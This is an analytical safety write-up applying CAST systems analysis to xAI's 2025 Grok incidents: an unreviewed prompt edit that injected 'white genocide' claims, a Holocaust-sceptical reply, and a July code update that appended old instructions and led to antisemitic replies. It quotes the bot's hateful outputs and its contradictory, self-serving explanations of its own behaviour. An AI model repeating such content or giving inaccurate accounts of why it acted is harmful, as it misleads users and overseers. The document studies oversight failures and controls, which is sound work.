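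The most detailed evidence comes from Grok itself, and it is weak. Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, what it presented as the "verbatim" instruction. According to this text, Grok was to accept "white genocide" as real and treat the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. It was to acknowledge the complexity of the issue but reflect this view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". In the longer version that Defector prints, Grok was also to stress the need for more primary data and remain sceptical of mainstream narratives.

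This closely matches the replies, including their hedging, but so would a text made up afterwards to explain them. The bot can search X, where thousands of people were discussing its behaviour that day. When CNBC asked it for an explanation, it referred to users' posts and news reports and inferred from them "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data" (NBC DFW, 2025). *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes Tufekci's own warning that there might have been no such system prompt, or a different one.

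Grok's explanations also contradicted one another. Some replies on Wednesday attributed the behaviour to instructions from xAI, but when CNBC asked whether somebody had programmed Grok to promote "white genocide", it said no. The next day, according to The Present Age (2025), the bot blamed an "over-weighted subset of training data" and denied any directive. After xAI's statement, it blamed a rogue employee.

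A model can sometimes repeat its instructions accurately, since they are part of the text it is continuing. Grok did so in February, and the public could rely on the line it quoted because Babuschkin confirmed it. In May xAI confirmed only that Grok had been directed to give a response on a political topic. Before the company had written anything, Fraser doubted the wording Grok gave but thought that it described what had "basically happened". Checking that wording against the original replies is hard because X removed so many of them, and Landymore could not verify all of the screenshots in circulation.

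### The reply about the Holocaust

On Thursday morning, the day after the off-topic replies, a user asked the bot how many Jews the Nazis had killed. It answered around six million, attributed this figure to "mainstream sources", and then called it doubtful without primary evidence, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The rest of the reply condemned the genocide. Extensive primary evidence supports the figure, including Nazi Germany's own records. Rolling Stone was the first to report the reply, according to The Independent (2025).

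In July, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk that xAI had blamed Grok's comment about the Holocaust on an "unauthorized modification". Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), cites two posts on X as evidence. One is Grok's reply, which its post number dates to 10:01 AM on 15 May, and the other is xAI's statement from eleven hours later. The statement does not support the claim, because it does not mention the Holocaust and the edit it describes concerned one political topic. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also says that xAI attributed the reply to the edit, but gives no source. On 19 May, The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the reply and the edit were connected.

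xAI's statement did not tie the Holocaust reply to the edit, but Grok did in some of its answers. When another user asked on Friday why it had been sceptical, Grok blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). Futurism (2025) found a similar answer about a "programming error", and another that defended the original reply as "nuanced, not skeptical". As with the "rogue employee", people treated the bot's explanation as the company's.

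The edit may still have caused the reply. The Decoder thought the reply could be a side effect, because Grok's supposed instruction told it to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But nobody has established that the text of that instruction is authentic, and the reply came almost 28 hours after the edit, when the talk of South Africa had already stopped.

A simpler explanation is the bot's ordinary prompt, which called for scepticism towards mainstream media. According to The Decoder, xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt by 16 May. If so, the template published at that time shows approved text. The New York Times found the same attitude in replies on different subjects. In one, the bot was "cautious about mainstream sources" on the career of the actor Timothée Chalamet. In another, it estimated a 60 to 70 per cent chance that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump had been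 at least partly staged.

An instruction to doubt the mainstream may help with questions about a disputed news story, but it does harm when the mainstream account is the historical record. If the instruction caused the Holocaust reply, text that xAI had approved was at fault, and stricter review of unauthorised edits would not have helped. The Decoder reported that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. It is unknown whether xAI had changed anything to cause this.

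### Suspicion of Musk

Many people suspected that Musk had ordered the edit or made it himself. He had spent months promoting the claim of a genocide in South Africa, where he grew up, and the day before the edit Grok had contradicted the video he shared. According to a 2023 report cited by Gizmodo, he had also flown back to Twitter's headquarters to demand changes to its algorithm because a Super Bowl post by President Biden had drawn 29 million views while his own had drawn 9 million. The February edit had protected him personally. xAI's impersonal wording in May added to the suspicion, and Gizmodo read it as a way to avoid calling the owner an employee.

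None of this shows that Musk was involved. The time of the edit isn't evidence either way. Some people joked that only Musk would be at work at 3:15 in the morning, but it was 1:15 in the afternoon in Qatar, where his plane was about to land during a Gulf trip with Trump. Gizmodo, which favoured the theory that he was involved, acknowledged that it had no proof. It also suggested that staff who had seen the bot contradict Musk might have wanted to tilt it in his favour without being told to. That would resemble the February incident, in which, according to Babuschkin, an employee thought the change would help. Grok's remark to CNBC that the instruction probably reflected "Elon Musk's influence" adds no evidence, since the bot was drawing on posts by people who already suspected him.

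## The May edit as a control action that skipped review

xAI's account does not explain how one person could change the bot's public replies without a second person reviewing the change. Investigators can answer much of that question without knowing who made the May edit. The analysis below appears to be the first published CAST analysis of the incident, and it relies on a public record that has little detail about what happened inside the company.

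### Losses, hazard and constraint

Leveson's method can be applied to almost any kind of loss, including damage to a company's reputation. In May, people who asked Grok about baseball or a puppy got a digression on South Africa, and readers of their threads came away thinking that a claim courts had rejected was still in dispute. An expert quoted in Newsday found this especially worrying because people "incorrectly" believe that such algorithms can settle what is true. xAI also lost trust, and conceded this when it said it hoped its remedies would "strengthen your trust in Grok". Outsiders can't measure either loss because the company did not disclose how many replies the edit affected.

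The hazard was a live bot whose instructions led it to bring a political claim into answers on unrelated subjects. It began when the edit took effect, before the first affected reply, and lasted until xAI restored the earlier prompt. The distinction between hazard and loss matters in practice because restoring the old prompt at 3:16 that morning, California time, would have ended the hazard with almost no loss.

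A suitable safety constraint is that no instruction reaches the live bot until someone other than its author has approved and tested it. The constraint has to cover more than the reply prompt, or it would miss instructions added at other steps. According to Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*, Colin Fraser, the data scientist who suspected a separate analysis step, wrote that xAI could use that step to pass the bot "content instructions that you're not supposed to see".

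"Tested" belongs in the constraint because approved text can also cause harm, as the line about extreme scepticism may have caused in the reply about the Holocaust.

The constraint that a second person must approve prompt changes stops people from acting alone, but it does much less against a bad decision from the top. If a company's owner wants a political claim in the prompt and an obedient colleague approves it, the company has kept to the constraint and the bot still spreads the claim. When the off-topic replies appeared, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it would be bad if widely used AIs "got editorialized on the fly" by the people who control them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

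Restoring text that has already passed review should not require a new approval, so that a repair doesn't have to wait for one in the middle of the night. Because some bad edits will get through, xAI must also be able to notice a harmful instruction after release and restore the last approved text within a fixed period.

### Who could change what

In Leveson's 2026 article, every controller has a responsibility, the authority to give certain commands, and accountability, which depends partly on feedback. The table applies this to the bot's prompt. The roles are inferred from xAI's statements, and one person may have filled several.

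| Controller | Authority | Feedback needed | What outsiders know about May |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's leadership | Decides who may change prompts and under what rules | Reports of incidents and skipped reviews | Its engineering chief knew of the February edit; any changes he then made are not public |
| Prompt engineers | Write and edit instructions | Test results and samples of live replies | At least one person could change the live prompt alone |
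| Reviewers and release tools | Approve or refuse an edit; put approved text live | The proposed text, test results and a record of what is live | A review process existed, and someone circumvented it |
| The bot (model and surrounding code) | Writes and posts each reply | The question, the thread and search results | No sign that any part of it broke |
| Monitoring staff and automated systems | Raise the alarm; possibly restore earlier text | Live replies, complaints and the live text itself | Automated systems existed; nobody outside knows whether they raised an alarm |
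| X users and reporters | None, though they can complain | The replies | A reporter drew attention to the fault about seven hours after the edit |

Changes officially go from the engineers through the reviewers to the live bot. The May edit showed that one person could also change the live bot directly. An investigator has to chart both routes, because a chart of the official one alone would look sound. Dutch inspectors had a similarly partial view before the Moerdijk explosion. Leveson writes that they confirmed companies had the right documents but made only a few spot checks on whether staff used them.

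The feedback path was also odd. The people known to have noticed the fault had no power to correct it, and those who had that power may have learned of the fault from them.

### Two models of the same edit

An analyst can place the edit in this structure either as a command or as a change of rules.

Viewed as a command, the edit is like a driver pressing the accelerator. Somebody at xAI is the controller, and the stream of public replies is the controlled process. The analysis then concentrates on what that person was allowed to do, what they believed about the bot, and what could have corrected the belief. This analysis suits the February incident well. By Babuschkin's account, an employee thought the change would help, and a colleague or a few test questions might have corrected that belief.

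The bot is also a controller. It receives a question and a thread, and selects a reply that alters what everyone in the thread reads. A controller need not have intentions; a thermostat is one. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be both controller and controlled. Their framework covers faults in, among other places, a controller's algorithm (how it decides) and its process model (its picture of the present situation). For the reply bot, the language model's weights and standing instructions serve as the algorithm, and the rest of the assembled context serves as the process model. On this view, the person who made the edit changed how the bot would choose its replies from then on.

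The rule-change view also depends on where the text entered, which is disputed. If somebody added a standing instruction to the reply prompt, as xAI's wording suggests, the algorithm changed. If Fraser was right, the reply model kept its approved instructions but worked from a briefing that kept raising South Africa, so the fault was in its process model. Similarly, the pilots of Comair flight 5191 had unchanged take-off rules but an outdated chart. A reviewer who read the reply prompt would spot an added instruction, but in Fraser's version would find nothing wrong without also inspecting the analysis step or the finished context.

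Treating a prompt edit as a command understates its effects. The cost of refunding one customer is known immediately, but the cost of changing a shop's refund rule depends on who comes in later. A prompt edit is like the rule change, because most of the questions it will affect have not been asked yet, so its author has no single result to inspect. The closest substitute is to test the edit on a range of questions beforehand.

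Prompt edits need management of change because they alter a system's design, yet someone can make them as fast as an operator presses a button. Leveson's example of a full control structure separates the people who develop a system from the people who operate it. Design changes normally go through the development side, which analyzes and tests them, while operators work within the finished design. If a company treats prompt edits as part of daily operation, people will expect them to be fast and see a second opinion as a delay.

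The same problem occurred at Moerdijk, where operators without the necessary experience wrote the work instructions for restarting the reactor and no safety expert reviewed them. Leveson also writes that most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements, the description of what the software should do. A system prompt is the closest thing to requirements that a chatbot receives in plain language, which is a reason to scrutinize it at least as much as other requirements.

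An analyst still needs the command view. Barrett and colleagues concentrate on systems in operation, so their framework helps an analyst find out how a bot with bad rules goes wrong, but it is less useful for finding out how an employee came to change the rules. To find that out, the analyst has to look at the employee's situation.

### The unsafe control actions

Mylius's four kinds of unsafe control action cover the main failures of 14 May. The first was the edit itself, a command that created the hazard. The edit's scope was as much at fault as its subject. An instruction on how to answer users' questions about farm murders in South Africa can be legitimate, but the bot brought up the murders under posts about other things.

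Nobody outside xAI knows whether the person who made the edit wanted Grok to bring up South Africa in unrelated replies. They may have meant the instruction only for questions on South Africa and misjudged how loosely a language model would apply it. Graham thought the replies looked like "buggy behavior" from a recent patch. That fits a misjudged scope better than a careful attempt at persuasion, since a skilled propagandist would be unlikely to start with a question about a streaming service's name. However, the unconfirmed wording that Grok gave out explicitly included unrelated questions, so if it were authentic, it would show that the replies were intended.

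The May edit wasn't properly reviewed, but it is less clear whose failure that was. If the author bypassed the reviewers, the reviewers had no chance to refuse the change. The unsafe action was then releasing the text without approval, and whoever set up the release tools to allow that shares responsibility. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, that colleague acted unsafely. xAI's word "circumvented" suggests that the author bypassed the reviewers, but it doesn't quite rule out a careless approval.

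The reversal came somewhere between seven and twelve and a half hours after the edit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) attributes news of the reversal to the company's post, but the text of the post, as VentureBeat printed it, does not mention one. Most of the first seven hours fell during the Californian night and early morning, since it was 10:29 a.m. there when the reporter Aric Toler drew attention to the replies.

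Staff who believed the approved prompt was live had no reason to look for another one. Their process model was wrong in the same way as that of the driver with the larger tyres. A simple program could have corrected it by comparing the live text with the last approved text every few minutes and alerting somebody when the two differed. The program would not need to judge political content or wait for a user to complain, but it would have to check every text that can instruct a model, including those for earlier steps.

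xAI's belated explanation did not mention South Africa, so people who had read that the claimed genocide there was an open question got no correction from the company.

### Why one person could bypass review

Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels, from lowest to highest: the events, the conditions that led directly to them ("who" and "how"), and the systemic reasons those conditions could arise. She expects work on the highest level to prevent the most accidents. xAI's statement describes the event, explains how it happened in half a sentence, and gives almost no systemic reasons.

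The best clue about access rights is xAI's promise that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, which means that at least one of them could in May. The review must have been either a rule that staff were expected to follow or a technical control that could be bypassed. Outsiders do not know how many people had this access, or whether they needed it for their work.

xAI has not disclosed how the May edit bypassed review. The company called the process a "code review", which suggests that its staff kept the prompts with its software, where a change normally waits until a colleague accepts it. Software companies often have other routes as well. Engineers may be able to alter a setting directly on a running system so that they can fix a fault at night, and administrators can often override a missing approval. Either would count as circumvention, but they would need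 different repairs, because blocking direct edits would not stop an administrator's override.

The evidence of pressure is only circumstantial, chiefly that the bot had publicly contradicted Musk the day before. VentureBeat considered a politically motivated stunt, a disgruntled employee and a bad experiment as explanations, but the evidence is not enough to choose between them. The motive matters for prevention, because an engineer who needs to experiment should get a copy of the bot that the public can't see, while someone with a grievance should not be able to access the live prompt alone.

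The February incident is better documented. After xAI reversed the edit, Babuschkin wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His claim was reasonable as a description of feedback, but nothing had prevented the edit, and xAI learned of it only because people outside the company went looking.

Leveson writes that managers at Moerdijk seemed to rely on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information and training to do so. Relying on X users to notice problems has the same weakness. They could read the prompt line itself in February, but in May they had only the bot's replies and its unreliable explanations of them.

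Shell also had warnings, because the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at its other plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. The February edit was a similar warning, since one person changed a live prompt on their own authority and did limited harm. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog summary of Leveson's handbook on CAST, recommends analysing accidents more deeply because an organisation can then study fewer of them and still learn more. A thorough study of the February edit might have shown that one person could change the live prompt without review.

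Babuschkin's explanation was that a newcomer had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a book on investigating human error, calls this kind of reasoning the "bad apple theory". He argues that throwing out a few bad apples leaves the underlying problem in place, and that accidents have several causes, each necessary but none sufficient alone. If xAI corrected one employee in February and changed nothing else, then by Dekker's argument the May edit was to be expected. But xAI may have introduced its review because of the February incident, in which case it drew the right lesson but failed to enforce the review. The public record does not show which happened.

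### Does the method excuse a deliberate act?

According to xAI, someone bypassed a review to make a public bot repeat a political message. This makes CAST's working assumption, that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, look naive. If every act made sense to the person at the time, it can seem that nobody is ever at fault, and the next employee who wants to spread a message has less to fear.

The MIT lecture slides on CAST recommend moving from "who" to "why", and the best defence of that advice is that the two questions serve different purposes. When a bank dismisses a clerk for stealing from the vault, its auditors still need to find out why one clerk could open it alone. Leveson applies the same thinking to security, where analysts using STPA list the scenarios that can lead to a loss without separating the intentional ones from the rest. A rule that two people must release a prompt protects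 against both a saboteur and a tired, well-meaning engineer.

Accountability also need not mean punishment. In his notes on Dekker's book, the software developer Ted Neward records the view that a systems approach has not been found to dilute personal accountability, though this is a modest finding and comes from an advocate of the approach. He also records the view that holding people accountable can mean letting them give their account of what happened. By that standard, xAI provided very little accountability. It named nobody and published no explanation from the person who made the edit.

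Organisations have their own reasons to blame an individual. The psychologist James Reason (1997) writes that familiar reactions to an incident, such as writing another procedure or "blame and train", may not make a system any more resistant to accidents, but they do reduce anxiety because people can see that something is being done. An anonymous culprit is especially convenient. The public learns that an individual broke the rules, and nobody has to explain who gave that individual access or who decided that a quick reversal was enough in February. A CAST analysis has to include the people who made those decisions, so it can be harder on a company's leaders than a search for the culprit.

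The objection is partly right. A checklist helps a forgetful engineer, but a determined one can tick the boxes anyway. Investigators who treated the May edit purely as a mistake would therefore recommend too little. They would also need to consider logs that an author cannot erase, narrower access rights and reviewers who do not work for the author. Investigators assume good faith because it helps them get useful answers from people, and they should stop when the evidence points to sabotage. No evidence about the motive for the May edit is public, so controls have to guard against both mistakes and sabotage.

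### The promised measures and the moment of exposure

The most important thing about each of xAI's promises is whether it works before or after exposure, when a change begins to affect replies the public sees.

Of the fixes xAI announced, only the "additional checks and measures" on edits were plainly preventive. They strengthen the step between the prompt engineers and the live bot, where the May edit got through. xAI did not describe them, so outsiders could not tell whether they were a stricter rule or a technical block on unreviewed edits. The company also promised review, but reading an instruction is different from testing it. A reviewer would probably have stopped the May edit because of its subject, but might approve an innocent-looking instruction that has bad effects.

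Even a small test would have caught a fault as common as the one in May. If one ordinary question in three set off the digression, the chance of ten unrelated questions all getting normal answers would be (2/3)^10, or less than 2 per cent. A rarer fault takes more questions to find. If it affected one reply in twenty, ten questions would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and a tester would need roughly 60 questions to bring that risk below 5 per cent. These figures assume that the answers are independent and that the test questions resemble those users really ask. The second assumption is harder to meet, because users of X ask about everything.

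MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (2025), a post-mortem from a network of people who run machine-learning systems, recommends treating prompts as rigorously as models, with recorded versions, tests and staged releases. In a shadow release, the new version answers real questions but users don't see the answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. A shadow release has a clear advantage for a bot that answers in public, because a canary release's mistakes still appear in users' threads. The post-mortem treats the unconfirmed wording of the edit as the likely cause, but its advice does not depend on that being right.

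Publishing the prompts on GitHub adds feedback from outside the company. xAI wrote that the public could review "every prompt change that we make", which leaves unclear whether they would see a change before or after it went live. The more serious problem is that staff copied the prompts to GitHub by hand. Someone who secretly adds an instruction to the live prompt is unlikely to copy it there, so the published files offered almost no protection against a repeat of the May edit.

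Publication would work much better with a technical link between the public files and the live bot. If the bot could load its instructions only from the public files, nobody could secretly edit the prompt. If software automatically copied the live prompt to GitHub, a secret edit would soon be visible. In July, Willison urged xAI to adopt automatic copying. Neither arrangement would cover instructions for other steps unless xAI published those too. Even careful publishers leave things out. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites Willison's finding that Anthropic's published prompts for its chatbot Claude omit the descriptions of the model's tools.

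The published files help outsiders check instructions that the company approved, since they could now read the line about extreme scepticism, connect it with bad answers and object. Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda on social media, thought that publication might be a good step or might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to keep audit trails for outputs and to disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to the news or an executive's decision. Such disclosure would cover changes made through further training, which a prompt file can't show.

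xAI did go further than most of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, found in November 2025 that it regularly released its full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Willison's verdict in 2026 was less generous. He called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems.

The round-the-clock team can act only after exposure, and xAI described it as a way to respond faster "if all other measures fail". It helps by shortening the time that a bad prompt stays live. At a tenth of the traffic that Mei and colleagues counted later that year, the bot would post about 1,400 replies an hour, or roughly 10,000 in seven hours. An unknown share of those would be affected. A team that restored the old prompt within an hour would prevent most of the damage.

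A fault like the one in May should be easy to notice. If a third of the replies were off topic, anyone who read twenty at random would almost certainly see it, though a slight political slant could go unnoticed for weeks. The people monitoring the bot also need the authority to act. xAI did not disclose whether they could restore an earlier prompt or switch the bot off without contacting someone else first.

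## July 2025: the antisemitic replies and xAI's account of the code update

xAI had to switch off Grok's reply bot on 8 July 2025, less than eight weeks after promising a 24-hour team to monitor Grok's answers. The company had changed the bot's published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, and Musk had been promising a different Grok since June.

### The weekend of 4–6 July

In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a Grok that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On 21 June he asked people on X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The answers Czopek collected include claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and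 that Michelle Obama is a man.

On Friday, 4 July, Musk said xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, he also said an upgrade would come "in a few days".

Some of Grok's answers drew attention before the published prompt changed. On Saturday the bot wrote that Musk and Trump's cuts to weather services had contributed to the deaths in that weekend's Texas floods. It also repeated an antisemitic stereotype, telling a user that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and that critics link this to subversive themes in films. Other answers favoured the Republican Party. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which one user remarked that the published prompts "haven't changed".

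At 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday, 6 July, xAI added several lines to the public files. For questions about current events, Grok was to look for sources from all sides and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI also instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, and never to mention these instructions unless a user asked about them directly.

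In an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that explains what AI can do, dated the change to Monday. The Verge gives a more exact time, and The New York Times, whose tests of Grok are summarised in The Decoder, also reports that the instruction was in place by 6 July. Staff copied the prompts to GitHub by hand, so the live bot may have received the new lines before they appeared there. This could explain some of Saturday's replies, though The Verge allowed that xAI might also have made other, unpublished changes.

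After the change, The Times asked Grok about political violence again. Grok replied that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents" since 2016, the opposite of its answer in June.

xAI also took some lines out. Mowshowitz quotes an observer, Wyatt Walls, who noticed that the company had removed advice to be cautious about X posts and web search results. That could matter at least as much as the new lines, since much of what the reply bot reads comes from strangers on X.

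xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the public files on the evening of Tuesday, 8 July. (Neumann and colleagues date the deletion to 9 July, probably because it was already the 9th in universal time.) Reports from that week, including NPR's, treated the line as the likely source of Tuesday's antisemitic replies. The company's own explanation, three days later, did not mention it. It blamed an older set of instructions, including a similar line about political correctness, which is easy to confuse with the published one.

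### Sixteen hours on Pacific time

xAI gave its times for the code update in Pacific time, while most reporters used Eastern. The table combines the company's times with those in The Verge, Czopek, Engadget and a CNN report, Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

| Pacific time | Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 PM | 7:01 PM | New lines appear in the published prompt |
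| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | Tuesday, about 2 AM | The code update takes effect |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | Morning or early afternoon | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
| Tuesday, about 3 PM | About 6 PM | The bot calls its earlier posts an error |
| Tuesday, about 3:13 PM | About 6:13 PM | xAI disables the bot |
| Tuesday, about 4 PM | About 7 PM | The @grok account posts xAI's first statement |
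| Late Friday 11 July | Late Friday or early Saturday | xAI apologises, explains the failure and turns the bot back on |

The update was live for about 16 hours, while the May edit was live for between 7 and 12.5 hours. This time xAI disclosed both the start and end times. According to its account, staff knew about the bad replies by noon in California, at least three hours before they disabled the bot.

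The shutdown may have happened in stages. NPR reported that the bot stopped giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon but kept replying with images for a while before stopping that too. People could still talk to Grok in its private tab on X, and Mowshowitz wrote the next day that, by all reports, the private version had not behaved like the public bot. xAI also said that the fault had affected no other service.

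### The replies

The best-documented thread began with a troll account named "Cindy Steinberg", which had called the children who died in the floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". On Tuesday a user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman in a video. Grok identified her as Steinberg, condemned her for celebrating the deaths and made an insinuating remark about her surname. When users asked what it meant, it replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism.

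The identification was false. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the account Grok tagged seemed to have nothing to do with the woman. According to CBS News, Grok admitted the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

Far-right users quickly noticed the replies. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted approvingly about them. Under his post, a user asked Grok to name the person from 20th-century history who could best handle "this problem", and Grok chose Adolf Hitler. When somebody asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

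Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later said this was satire. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent stories about rape. Will Stancil, one of the people in these stories, publicly offered to take part in a lawsuit, partly to make xAI disclose how Grok came to write them.

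Mowshowitz cautions that people pick the worst replies to share, and that a user's message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the bot received. He still found the replies extremely bad after allowing for both. Engadget reports that the bot sometimes made Nazi references unprompted. xAI deleted many of the replies and later acknowledged the behaviour, but did not disclose how many replies were affected.

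### First reactions and first explanations

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the replies "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple" (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, German broadcaster DW). The League had defended Musk earlier that year, though many other Jewish organisations had not.

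Maginative (2025) reports that Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content after the bot insulted President Erdoğan, and that Poland announced it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians. On Wednesday Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, announced that she was leaving, but she did not say whether Grok had anything to do with her decision.

In July, xAI used the Grok account for its own announcements, which made it easier to confuse the company's statements with the bot's replies. At about 6 PM Eastern on Tuesday, the bot wrote that its praise of Hitler had been "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". An hour later, the same account posted a statement from xAI. CBS News treats this post as the company's statement, while Burke attributes it once to xAI and once to Grok. People had already confused the bot with the company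 in May.

In its statement on Tuesday, xAI said it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a check between the model and publication. It also said that users helped it find where training could be improved, as if the fault were in the model. On Wednesday, Musk instead wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, and that xAI was dealing with it.

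### The appended instructions

xAI's full explanation came more than three days after the shutdown. It called an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" the root cause. A code path is one of the routes that a program can take when it runs, and this one was upstream because it ran before the language model received its context. On the night of 7 July the update set off an action that nobody had intended, which added a set of old instructions to the model's input.

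Both the code and the instructions were "deprecated", meaning they were still in the system but were no longer supposed to be used. By xAI's account, the instructions came back without anyone deciding to restore them, unlike in May, when somebody deliberately edited the prompt.

xAI (2025) lists eleven appended instructions. Six deal mostly with content and attitude. The bot had to mention any news or backstory related to a post and avoid stating the obvious. It was to be a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" with an occasional joke, "based" being internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects. It should speak plainly, without being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It should also be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media, and promise users no action on their accounts.

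The other five, under the heading "Formatting", told the bot to reflect a post's tone, reply as a human would, leave out links, admit when it was guessing, and answer in the language of the post.

To find out which of these lines caused the hateful replies, staff ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. For example, they could give the bot one of the offending threads with all eleven instructions, then repeat the test with a different line removed each time. If the hateful reply stops when a line is removed, that line contributed to it.

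Removing one line at a time can miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce a hateful reply, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Testers would have to remove lines in groups. Eleven lines make 55 pairs and 165 sets of three, and each combination needs several runs because a model can answer the same text differently. xAI wrote that it had carried out "multiple ablations and experiments" but did not publish the results, so outsiders don't know how much each line contributed.

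The company blamed three lines, which Engadget and Gold both quote:

- the line about speaking plainly even if this offends "politically correct" people;
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", which the bot was to reflect in its response;
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already said.

The second and third instructions come from the "Formatting" list. A reviewer looking for political bias would probably overlook both because they look like style advice. The three do not include the instruction to be extremely sceptical, which looks more dangerous and closely resembles one in the template xAI published in May.

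According to xAI, the lines led the bot to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances in order to be engaging. xAI says they also made the bot reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread, and put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing to answer. In describing this last effect, xAI quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", but those words are not in its own list, so they must be a paraphrase of the second line.

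The bot always received the thread as part of its context, and according to xAI, the update changed what the bot did with it. Gold wrote that the update had the chatbot "refer to" users' posts, which could give the impression that reading the thread was new.

### One thread under the three lines

An invented thread shows how the lines could work together. A user complains that people from the next village, Eastbrook, got every plot in the town's new allotment garden. Someone answers, "Typical Eastbrook." A third user writes, "@grok how do they keep getting away with it?"

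The question assumes that somebody has cheated. With its ordinary instructions, the bot would probably look for evidence, find none, and say that the council gave out the plots from a waiting list.

The appended lines make that answer less likely. The thread is resentful, and the bot is supposed to reflect its tone. The bot is also supposed to be engaging and to sound like a person who might be taking part, and a correction about waiting lists would be the dullest post in the thread. The bot might still avoid blaming a whole village because that would be offensive, but the line about political correctness makes giving offence more acceptable. "Funny how it's always Eastbrook" becomes a plausible reply.

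That reply joins the thread. Suppose a fourth user then asks, "@grok so what should we do about them?" The code collects the thread again, and the model receives a more hostile text than before, part of it under its own name. If the model matches that tone, its new reply will be more hostile than its last, and the next reply will build on it. A user who enjoys provoking the bot can also make each question a little worse than the one before.

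The same three lines would produce a friendly remark about the icing under a photograph of a birthday cake. They cause harm in threads that are already hostile, so the amount of damage depends on what users write.

The Steinberg thread followed a similar course, from an insinuation about a surname to questions about what the insinuation meant, and then to an invitation to name a historical figure. Mowshowitz had suggested such a spiral two days before xAI published its explanation. He argued that once a model has written something hateful, it predicts what the author of such a text would write next.

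Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that he was not surprised by the replies, because developers initially train language models on unfiltered internet text. He said the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce hateful material from that text. The tone-matching explanation fits a hostile thread well, but it is harder to apply to the unprompted Nazi references that Engadget mentions, because a harmless thread has no hateful tone to match.

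### The tests and the repairs

xAI's statement also describes the testing that it says comes before any change to the bot. When there is a new version of the language model, staff first evaluate it by itself, for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". They then connect it to the rest of the reply bot and test the complete system for truthfulness and behaviour. This stage includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. It also covers the bot's own system prompt and its tools, which xAI says it tests "against the distribution of personas on X", presumably meaning the range of people the bot will meet there. After release, technical staff monitor the replies and also use feedback from X users.

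The steps xAI describes start with a new model, but the July update changed only the code around an existing one. xAI did not say which of the tests, if any, it ran on that update.

xAI said it had deleted the appended instructions, removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", meaning it had reorganised the code. It reported testing the whole bot again, partly by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. It also said it had added further steps before release and "observability systems", tools that let staff see what a running program is doing. It promised to publish the bot's new prompt on GitHub.

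The simulations are the most specific of these measures. They can test whether the bot still gives the same answers to the same threads, but not how it will respond to hostile threads that nobody has written yet. xAI gave no details of the new tools or release steps. It also did not mention the measure it had announced on Tuesday, which was to block hate speech before the bot posted it, so it is unclear whether that was a lasting filter or an emergency measure.

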